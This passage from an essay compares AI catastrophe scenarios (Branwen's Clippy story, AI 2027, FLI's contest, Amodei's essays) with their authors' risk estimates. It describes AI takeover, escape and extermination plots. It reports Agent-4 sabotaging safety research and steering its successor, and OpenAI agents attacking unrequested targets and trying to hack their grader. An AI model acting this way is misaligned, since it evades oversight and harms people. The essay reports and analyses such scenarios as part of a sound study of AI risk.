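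Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, published the short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" in March 2022. An AI in training at a large technology company reads about "Clippy", a hostile AI named after Microsoft's old office assistant, and begins to act as Clippy would. It escapes, copies itself across the internet and quickly takes over, killing humanity. Branwen linked to real machine learning research throughout the text to show that a very fast takeover might need no techniques beyond those known in 2022. He did not assign a probability to the story.

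Branwen's and Christiano's scenarios have the same kind of ending but imply different advice. Branwen's plot is a modern version of the sudden takeover that Christiano had called unlikely three years earlier. If Branwen's version is right, safety depends on what happens inside one company over a few days, whereas under Christiano's there might be years of visible trouble, and the difficulty would be getting anyone to act on it.

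### Which catastrophes the researchers thought likely

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke et al., 2021) describes an online survey from August 2020 on which of several competing stories people in the field believed. The three researchers sent it to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, most of them at leading organisations that included Bostrom's institute, FLI, MIRI and AI Impacts, and 75 (56%) replied.

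Clarke and colleagues told the respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and asked how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. A sixth option covered any other scenario.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little that people value |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Training accidentally produces many influence-seeking AIs, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence |
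| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some of their influence |
| War | Humans cause the catastrophe with weapons, in a war that would not have been catastrophic without advances in AI |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind |

The medians for the five named scenarios ranged from 10% to 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios", because a few people gave very high answers.

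Most respondents had definite preferences among the scenarios, which these averages hide. Of the respondents, 64% gave at least three of the options 10% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one person. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%. Clarke and colleagues measured the spread by the average distance between an answer and the mean, which was 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been zero if everyone had agreed, and about 28 under total polarisation, with six equal camps each certain of a different option. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

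"Superintelligence" was the scenario people had written up most, and it had received far more scrutiny than the others, but respondents' median estimate for it was about the same. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of it. Respondents gave the most probability to "other scenarios", and most of those they described in the comments had no public write-up. This result is partly an artefact, since a catch-all category should get more probability than a single scenario. Even so, a typical respondent thought there was about a one in five chance that the catastrophe would be something outside the five most prominent scenarios.

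The survey fits poorly with the simple idea that vivid stories persuade the people who spend time with them. The respondents had probably thought about Bostrom's scenario more than almost anyone else, and most had become less convinced by it. But Clarke and colleagues point out that people may have lowered their estimates because they now expected another kind of catastrophe to come first. Someone who starts with two possible catastrophes and later learns of four more will usually give the first two a smaller share of the total risk, even if both seem as plausible as ever.

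Published stories also appear to have overrepresented misaligned AI. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, which left about half for war, misuse and everything else. Bostrom, Christiano and Branwen all wrote mainly about misaligned AI, so people who learned about AI catastrophe from the famous stories would have heard much less about the other risks, even though the researchers took them equally seriously.

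Every question assumed a catastrophe, so these figures do not show how likely respondents thought one was. Clarke and colleagues advise caution with the results and say they would change many things about the survey if they ran it again.

### The vignettes workshop and a story without an ending

*AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes an effort by AI Impacts to collect short, concrete and plausible histories of the future. Writers would draft a story, ask others which parts seemed unrealistic, and revise it until the complaints subsided. Its aims included checking whether abstract views about AI, such as claims about extinction and proposals for safety, could be turned into a believable series of events, and reducing bias by illustrating a wider range of possibilities. The organisers admitted that they had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set of scenarios, so the collection would still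 depend on who took part and what they chose to write.

AI Impacts ran two small workshops. Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, organised one online in June 2021. Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views, and those who preferred not to write could criticise instead.

The participants disagreed about what they were supposed to be doing. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo recalls that some people, including him, started in the present and wrote a series of dated events. Many others treated it as a fiction exercise and described, say, a day in 2035 on which the main character talks to her AI husband. He gives no numbers for the two groups and says his memory of the event is rusty. (He initially placed it in 2019.)

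An author who opens a scenario with people eating breakfast in 2035 has already decided that people are still alive then, and may never need to explain how they got there. Starting in the present means explaining each step, but the author can, at least in principle, discover where the story goes by writing it.

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) expanded Kokotajlo's workshop piece into one of the most detailed forecast scenarios of the period. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year. He explained that "most stories are written backwards", from an ending the author already has in mind, and he wanted to avoid this. He also thought Christiano's stories were useful but needed more detail, because they contained no dates, durations or numbers.

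Writing a scenario forwards makes it harder to pick an ending first and then make the events fit it. The author's beliefs still affect every step, and the whole story can be very unlikely even when each step is sensible. If each of five years has a 70% chance of being roughly right, given the years before it, the chance that all five are roughly right is only 17% (0.7⁵). Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge quickly from his account, and said he had sometimes kept an implausible development because he couldn't think of a better one.

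In the published story, companies build larger and larger models until 2023, when enthusiasm for AI peaks. It fades in 2024. By 2025, the interesting work is making models run for longer and combining them into "bureaucracies", in which each copy does part of a task. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. Meanwhile, political groups use AI for propaganda and censorship, and the internet splits into territories with different approved opinions. World economic growth doesn't noticeably change.

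The story stops there, though Kokotajlo had intended to continue to "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." He posted the first five years to get comments that would help him write the rest, but never finished it. He later explained that AI took over in his draft for 2027, and that he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about and wanted to put the earlier years online first. At the time, his median year for advanced AI was about 2029, and he expected the story to reach the singularity between 2027 and 2029.

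Kokotajlo later guessed that many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away had found *What 2026 looks like* about right without seeing what it implied. He thought the AI systems he described for 2026 already had early versions of the abilities needed for a takeover. The story would count as "no catastrophe" in an anthology, although Kokotajlo had an AI takeover in the next chapter.

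The published years held up well. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Clara Collier (2026) reviewed them with Kokotajlo and credited him with foreseeing the scale of training costs and revenue in 2023, the shift in 2025 from larger models to longer-running ones, and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. He placed the chip conflict between the United States and China in 2024, two years late, and expected new chip factories too soon. His clearest miss was also the gloomiest part of the story, the flood of AI propaganda and the divided internet. He told Collier, however, that he was still unsure how much covert propaganda there was.

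This record gave Kokotajlo credibility when he led the team that wrote AI 2027, but it covers only the part he published. His success at extrapolating chatbots and spending for five years cannot tell readers how well he predicts whether a machine takes over, because that is a different task.

To explain why so few such stories exist, Kokotajlo told Sun that dozens of people could probably have written an equally accurate one, but were busy building AI at OpenAI and Anthropic or working on its safety. He also thought some people avoid writing scenarios so that nobody can later criticise their predictions. If he is right, spare time and a willingness to look foolish help determine who writes scenarios, along with fear of catastrophe. The first two have no obvious connection with p(doom), so they could limit the number of authors without making the group more pessimistic.

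### A contest that fixed the ending

In 2022, FLI ran a contest in which it chose the ending and entrants had to explain it. The rules on FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* page required every entry to describe a world in 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China had to be in a steady, if uneasy, balance of power. The world could not be a dystopia or have suffered major wars or other global catastrophes. Entries had to be plausible, but not necessarily probable.

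Each team submitted a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to a set of questions, and a piece of art, music or video. The timeline and the short stories match the two formats that had divided the vignettes workshop. In several of their answers, entrants had to explain how the happy ending had come about, for example how their world had kept AGI safe and avoided an AI arms race.

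FLI was an unexpected sponsor of hopeful stories, since people usually associated it with worries about extinction. In its launch post, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, it said it wanted people to think about what a good future would contain, and hoped to find policy ideas and new collaborators. In *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest*, a podcast interview with two of the organisers, Yelizarova argued that good futures are harder to imagine than bad ones because the author has to solve unsolved problems. If she is right, authors will write fewer detailed happy endings than unhappy ones even if they consider both equally likely. The $20,000 first prize was a way to pay for the extra work.

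The rules annoyed some of the people who thought most about AI. One commenter on the launch post strongly expected superintelligence to arrive within a couple of years of AGI and then completely transform the world, so he or she concluded that no story could follow the rules and be plausible. Another found the rules "actively inconsistent" and worried that the stories would spread false assumptions. A third thought entrants could follow the rules plausibly by using "AGI" for a weaker system that came several years before the transformation. One of the people responsible for the rules, who had wanted a world that was interesting but "not too interesting", replied that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that superintelligence would take more than five years to follow AGI.

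The organisers set the mood of the ending and, by asking for a recognisable world five years after AGI, also ruled out a rapid intelligence explosion. That requirement probably discouraged people who expected one from entering.

Even so, 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries took part, and FLI chose 20 finalists. The finalists whose backgrounds are known were varied. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022) profiles Rebecca Rapple, who entered alone from Portland, Oregon, and a team of three from Nairobi. Rapple imagined an AI connected to nearly every human brain that runs a currency people earn by helping others. Humans don't directly control the AI, but it loves everyone, and people trust it. Her ending is meant to be happy, but it might count as doom under the definitions that include disempowerment.

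The winner, Mako Yass from Auckland, had a background in computer programming and analytic philosophy, and called himself a "stray philosopher-designer". In his world, "To Light", an AI-designed pill cures most diseases and greatly extends life, wealth is almost perfectly equal, and some people copy their minds into machines. Yet Yass was particularly worried about AI systems that surpass humans, according to FLI's podcast series *Imagine A World* (2023). In "To Light", people avoid disaster because they can test what an AI really intends before anyone releases it.

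Professional risk researchers also did well. Seven people from two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, won a second prize. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes their world, in which a vast computer under Antarctica coordinates a network of AI administrators. A United Nations agency checks that the system takes account of different cultures' values. The researchers attributed their happy ending mainly to a huge increase in alignment funding from the late 2020s.

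Jackson Wagner, whose team took another second prize, reviewed his rivals' entries and his own in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. His entry is based on the belief that existing governments are not fit to manage powerful AI. In his world, governments first improve by adopting prediction markets and new forms of voting, then recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan. Wagner's later post, *FLI podcast series Imagine A World*, covers an entry from the University of Bristol in which AGI is expensive, heavily regulated and rarely used by the public. In the Nairobi team's world, current AI methods stall, and AGI comes from digital copies of the structure of the human brain, which people raise almost like children. The team limited how fast these digital people could think or improve themselves, to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion.

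Several winners therefore kept AGI scarce, slow or tightly restricted. They may have believed that this was the safest course, but it was also the easiest way to include AGI while keeping the world familiar, as the rules required.

The contest works as a rough natural experiment because FLI's brief, not the entrants' estimates of risk, determined the ending. If 40 of the 144 teams had put the risk of catastrophe at 60% and the other 104 had put it at 5%, all 144 worlds would still have ended well. If FLI had instead asked how AI destroyed civilisation by 2045, the same teams, with the same beliefs, would have written 144 disasters. In either case, pessimists and optimists would have written the same ending, so the ending is not evidence of how likely an author thinks catastrophe is.

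The contest was not a clean experiment. FLI did not ask entrants for their p(doom), and there was no comparison group free to choose its own endings. Optimists may have been keener to enter, and the judges may have preferred certain kinds of hope. The contest can show that people, including some who are seriously worried about AI, will write hopeful endings when the rules require them, but not how many would have chosen such endings themselves.

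The authors' beliefs still showed in what they thought had to go right. Yass's scenario depended on a reliable test of an AI's intentions, the Cambridge team's on money for alignment, and Wagner's on better governments. "Hall of Mirrors", by Michael Vassar, a former president of the organisation that became MIRI, came closest to breaking the rules and won a third prize. In it, researchers are still cautiously testing AGI and have not released it. Meanwhile, narrower AI has trapped people in separate media bubbles, governments are losing the ability to govern, and few people can tell whether a stranger online is human. The entry kept to the rules because living standards have risen and no catastrophe has happened.

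## From 2023: company leaders, former staff and governments write their own futures

In the previous decade, most of the well-known authors studied AI risk and had little say in what AI companies built. From 2023, company leaders, researchers who had just left AI companies, and governments increasingly published their own scenarios. Company leaders see new models before the public does, so they may know things that outside authors don't. They can also help bring about the future they describe, so their essays are partly plans. And they own shares in companies whose value depends on what people expect from AI. They may write cheerful endings because they believe them, but they may also be promoting their companies.

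Few of these works are strictly scenarios, because most describe a future or argue for one without telling events in order. They still have endings, and one author has stated his odds several times.

### Dario Amodei's odds and his essays

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported that at a conference in July 2023 he guessed things would go really well, but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gave his range as 10–25%. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

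Those two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre outcome, so he probably meant them roughly. He also didn't define "wrong" or "badly". The rise from 10–20% to 25% could be a small change of mind, a change of definition or a different round number.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, describes a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he described the five to ten years after its arrival.

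In those years AI helps defeat most diseases, billions of people escape poverty, and liberal democracy revives. The change is fast but not instant, because cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, and people are slow to change laws and habits. For developing countries, Amodei's "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year, which would make an economy about six times as large after ten years. He was much less sure how people would earn a living once AI could do everything better and more cheaply. He suggested a universal basic income as part of the answer, but thought nobody had yet worked out the rest.

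Amodei explained that he had rarely written about AI's benefits because he thought market forces would deliver many of them anyway, while the risks depended on what people did, so his effort counted for more on the risks. He also worried that an AI company praising AI would sound like a propagandist. He disliked it when company leaders talked like prophets, and he thought a science-fiction tone put most readers off. He wrote the essay despite these concerns because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people and they needed something to fight for. He also wanted to correct the impression that he was a "doomer".

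So Amodei fixed the ending in advance, as Christiano had, and readers can't infer his odds from it. He also considered a good outcome the most likely, but he does not seem to have chosen his ending for that reason. In the part on politics, he says the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". If the complete ending requires that triumph, he cannot have thought that ending probable, even if he gave good outcomes in general a 75% chance.

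In January 2026 Amodei turned to the dangers of AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* asks the reader to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own. Terrorists might use them to kill large numbers of people, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even peaceful geniuses could cause mass unemployment, concentrate wealth, or change the world so quickly that they caused problems no one foresaw.

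Amodei presented the two essays as companions, the first describing a civilisation that had come through safely and the second describing the dangers it would have to survive. He still thought the odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully, and he rejected the idea that misalignment was inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the second essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". In the *Fortune* article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei's purpose clearly changed between October 2024 and January 2026, but there is little sign that his estimate of the odds did.

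Amodei's next change of position is harder to explain by purpose alone. In January, he called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because other companies or authoritarian states would carry on. He thought at most a slight slowdown was possible, if export controls on chips held the autocracies back. By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

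Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He also thought that extra time had become more useful. In 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous AI would behave. He believed that a year or two of additional research with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

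He therefore saw the near-term danger as more urgent than before, but he no longer gave an overall probability. In a CNN interview that month, quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he said there was some chance of things going wrong, but that it was "not all that high". He thought it more useful to ask which path the industry would take, since the risk was very low on the right path and higher on the wrong one. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and rejected the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

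It makes sense to split the risk by path, but the total does not go away. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% on the right path and 45% on the wrong one. If the two paths are equally likely, the total is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45% = 25%,

which happens to be Amodei's figure from 2025. If the industry has an 80% chance of taking the right path, the total falls to 13%. Amodei gave none of these numbers, and without a view on how likely the industry is to behave well, nobody can work out whether his estimate has risen or fallen since September 2025.

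### Sam Altman and Leopold Aschenbrenner

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has written shorter and more optimistic essays. In "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024), he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away; three thousand days would be late 2032. He expected enormous prosperity, with disruption to jobs as the main downside. "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) is closer to a scenario because it gives dates: agents that do real intellectual work in 2025, systems that produce new insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that do useful physical work in 2027. In the 2030s, intelligence and energy become abundant, but people still love their families and swim in lakes. But Altman says companies must first solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

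Neither essay gives a probability of catastrophe. Amodei said he was describing what would happen if everything went right. Altman made a stronger claim, presenting his good future more or less as a forecast, and gave readers less to judge it by.

Altman used to sound much gloomier. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In early 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Without dated estimates of the risk from him, outsiders can't tell whether he has become more confident since then or has decided that a chief executive should write about other things.

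Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. OpenAI accused him of leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that his complaints about the company's poor security had contributed to his dismissal. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays totaling about 165 pages.

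Aschenbrenner based his timeline on trends in computing power and algorithms. The computing power used to train the leading models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together, these multiply "effective" computing power by about ten each year, or 10,000 in four years. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use a computer and work on long tasks. He compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4, four years later, to a bright high-school student. He thought it plausible that another jump of that size would produce AI able to do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. Huge numbers of copies could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and superintelligence would follow by the end of the decade.

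The weakest step is the comparison with schoolchildren. The growth in computing power can be measured, but nobody knows how much more is needed to get from an AI that performs like a bright student to one that performs like a researcher, or whether the same kind of progress leads there.

Aschenbrenner considered the control of superintelligence an unsolved problem. He was optimistic that researchers could solve it, but feared they would get it wrong in the rush of an intelligence explosion. He also feared that China would steal the leading models or build its own first. He gave no overall probability of catastrophe.

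The future Aschenbrenner recommends follows from both fears. American companies lock down their secrets and build their data centres in the United States or allied democracies. By 2027 or 2028 the government takes charge of a national project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. The United States and its allies keep a lead large enough that they can use part of it to work on safety, and later offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accept limits on dangerous uses. He thought the government project would happen anyway, and also that it should.

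Four months later, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a similar plan, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in AI and shares the benefits with countries that support it. Both authors wanted a lead over China partly because it would allow more time for safety. But a reader who feared misaligned AI more than China could accept Aschenbrenner's timeline and conclude the opposite, because racing also leaves less time for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, emphasized the danger of misaligned AI much more in *AI 2027*, which he and his co-authors published the following year.

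### Whether money explains the endings

When Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI. By 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. An investor who expects AGI soon can profit when others come to agree, so he had a motive to persuade them. But someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would also want to invest in it. The firm's existence is consistent with both self-interest and sincere belief, as is much of the evidence about motives.

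The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry's power, makes the broadest case that these futures serve commercial interests. AI companies tell investors that AGI is close, which helps justify enormous spending on computing power. The institute counts Amodei's image of geniuses in a data centre as industry marketing. It argues that warnings of extinction often have the same effect as promises, because they too make flawed systems seem all-powerful and encourage the United States to race China to build them.

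This argument is mainly about the stories' effects, and a story can help a company even if the author believes all of it. Also, if hopeful and frightening essays both attract investment, a wish for investment can explain why a company leader publishes something dramatic, but not why he chooses one ending over the other.

More specific versions are easier to test. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public on the basis of a potential $30 trillion market. His objection to letting Amodei set the pace would hold even if Amodei were sincere.

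Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed the call to slow down, and that Altman promised OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Their support is weak evidence against the theory that the call mainly protected the leader, since companies further back should then have opposed it. Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, so he may have given up little by supporting the call. And Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, sees Anthropic and OpenAI as so far ahead of everyone else that a slowdown might protect both.

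Statements an author made before having anything to sell are better evidence. Altman's 2015 warning predates OpenAI, so OpenAI's interests cannot have caused it. But he became more optimistic after he had a product to sell, which fits the commercial explanation. Amodei was working on AI safety by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and his public estimate of the risk did not fall as Anthropic grew.

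If warnings are marketing, company leaders should sound more frightened in public than in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, claimed the reverse when he resigned in September 2026. In a post that NDTV quotes, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose calm language for the press but express fear privately. This is only one person's account, and outsiders can't check it, but if he is right, commercial pressure makes public statements less alarming. Amodei made a related accusation that month, saying in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks.

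Another test is whether leaders make real sacrifices. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also cites the company's support for regulation as a sign of independence, since people had warned him that it could lead to unfavourable treatment. He adds that Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold in the year it was speaking out, which suggests the stance did the company little harm. A large sacrifice that outsiders could verify, and that did little for the company's reputation, would be much more convincing.

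The best evidence would be dated risk estimates from the same people before and after they joined or left an AI company. If financial interest shapes belief, people should become more optimistic when they acquire shares and less optimistic when they sell them. But new hires might also change their minds because of what they learn at the company, so it would help to compare people who did similar work for different pay.

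Company leaders accused of salesmanship can reply that they publish warnings as well. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such a warning would be an unusual way to advertise a product. When an Anthropic researcher's warning drew accusations of "fear marketing" shortly before the company's planned share sale, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) answered that some of the most influential people in AI had held similar views for years. Among them was Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research helped make modern AI possible, who has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%.

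The AI Now Institute's argument covers general warnings like that, since they make the technology sound powerful. It works less well for warnings that come with restrictions on the company itself. In November 2026 Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Those limits would restrict the most valuable thing a leading company could do with its models. The proposal does not prove good faith, because rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, but vague talk of extinction would have been a way to impress investors with less sacrifice by the company.

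Interests other than money can also shape a belief. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei "has to" believe that careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to set a good example. Amodei also has a personal reason to hope. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next few years, according to Fortune (2025). That loss could explain why he wrote an essay about curing diseases at least as well as his financial interest could.

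### The British government's five futures

In October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety, the UK Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which contains five scenarios for 2030 rather than a single ending. The office advises ministers and helps departments plan for the long term. Its officials drew on experts from industry, universities, civil society and other parts of government, so the scenarios don't reflect any one person's estimate of the risk.

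The scenarios come from a planning technique based on axes of uncertainty. Planners list the forces that could shape the future, then judge how much each one matters and how predictable it is. They include the important, predictable forces in every scenario and turn the important, unpredictable ones into axes. They then give each scenario a position on every axis, so two axes with two positions each give four scenarios. The office used five axes: how capable AI becomes, who owns and controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

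| Scenario | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Very capable open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies use capable but narrow systems to automate jobs, and the public turns against AI |
| AI "Wild West" | Many groups run moderately capable systems, and criminals and hostile states use them in ways the authorities struggle to control |
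| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Highly capable systems spread quickly through the economy, and nobody can test the most capable one fully |
| AI Disappoints | AI improves only a little, and few people find it very useful |

The office did not assign probabilities to these futures or name one as the expected course. Ministers could test a policy in all five and see where it failed. An author who follows the most likely branch at each step produces one story, which readers naturally take as the forecast. The office built its set from axes, so "AI Disappoints" has the same standing as "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", whatever the officials thought of their chances. As with Tegmark's twelve outcomes, this does not mean that all the futures are equally likely.

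The method reduces the influence of the authors' beliefs but does not remove it. Five axes with only two positions each allow 32 combinations, and someone had to choose five of them. All five contain problems for a government to solve, which suits a paper written for a safety summit, but none is as hopeful as *Machines of Loving Grace* and none ends in extinction. The office discussed extinction separately and concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule it out, although many experts considered it very unlikely.

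The choice of 2030 also shapes the ending of "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge". People depend more and more on a system they cannot fully test, and the scenario stops before they find out whether it is safe.

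## April 2025: AI 2027, its authors' estimates and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the easiest scenario to compare with its authors' beliefs, because they wrote two endings, published the forecasts behind the story, and later described in interviews how they had decided what would happen. It also reached far more readers than most scenarios do. About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had read the scenario.

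### The story and its fork

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands for whichever firm is in the lead. OpenBrain uses each of its AI models to help build the next. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal a copy of one model, and the theft keeps China only a few months behind. OpenBrain's research keeps accelerating, and by September a system called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human.

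Agent-4 is misaligned. It wants to continue its research and gain influence, and it cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. It plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. Researchers find signs of misalignment but no proof. For example, Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been devoting part of its ability to sabotaging the work. A whistleblower leaks their memo, and a committee of ten company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

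In the "race" ending, a narrow majority votes to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which soon makes most of the important decisions in the company and the government. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a treaty between their countries and design a joint successor that serves the two AIs. Robot factories spread. In mid-2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

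In the "slowdown" ending, a narrow majority votes the other way. OpenBrain rebuilds its models so that people can follow their reasoning, then has a few months to align them and succeeds. China's AI is still misaligned, but the two sides reach a deal. In the closing paragraphs people settle the solar system, though a small group may still hold enormous power.

### Who wrote it

Three of the five authors worked on the scenario full time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *What 2026 looks like*, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. At the time, refusing meant giving up shares worth millions of dollars. He then founded the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland had researched how to make AI systems more robust and ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen had been a safety researcher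 at MIRI and had founded the Center for AI Policy.

Romeo Dean worked part time while finishing a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the text in a livelier style.

AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, gives the fullest account of who did what. Lifland wrote the first version in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of the year. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the broad plot, though all three discussed and worked on everything. Towards the end, Larsen drafted much of the text while Lifland worked on the forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve afterwards. Dean forecast computing power and security. Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others, but Lifland thinks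 he probably contributed a lot to its success.

### What each author expected

The authors' estimates of the probability of catastrophe are harder to find than the dates they predict. Alexander puts his at about 20%, though he admits on Astral Codex Ten that the figure is less exact than it looks. He sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development, which he says ought to lower his estimate to perhaps 12%. He leaves it at 20%, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and partly, he suspects, because he has become attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

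The figure usually given for Kokotajlo comes from a June 2024 *New York Times* report that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. In a Q&A with the team on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter gave 20–70% as the range for people like Alexander and Kokotajlo, which matches the figures given for the two men but is no better as evidence. Lifland gave AXRP no overall number and said he was generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well. Larsen and Dean do not seem to have published estimates.

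| Author | Probability of catastrophe | Timeline around April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 70%, as reported in 2024 | Median year for AGI: 2028 |
| Lifland | No overall figure | Median year for AGI: about 2031 |
| Larsen | No first-hand figure found | 2027 at or near the most likely year |
| Dean | No first-hand figure found | 2027 at or near the most likely year |
| Alexander | About 20% | Median in the late 2020s or early 2030s |

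The dates for Kokotajlo and Lifland come from Lifland's recollection in 2026. The entries for Larsen and Dean are based on his remark that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

If the reported 70% is right, Kokotajlo's estimate was more than three times Alexander's, yet both men put their names to the same two endings. Alexander wrote much of the prose that readers found so frightening, although his estimate is the lowest on the list and he thinks extinction fairly unlikely. He didn't choose the plot. Kokotajlo says in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the events were the team's best guess, and that Alexander rewrote the text to make it more entertaining.

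### How there came to be two endings

The authors wrote the story forwards, one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and wrote the story again.

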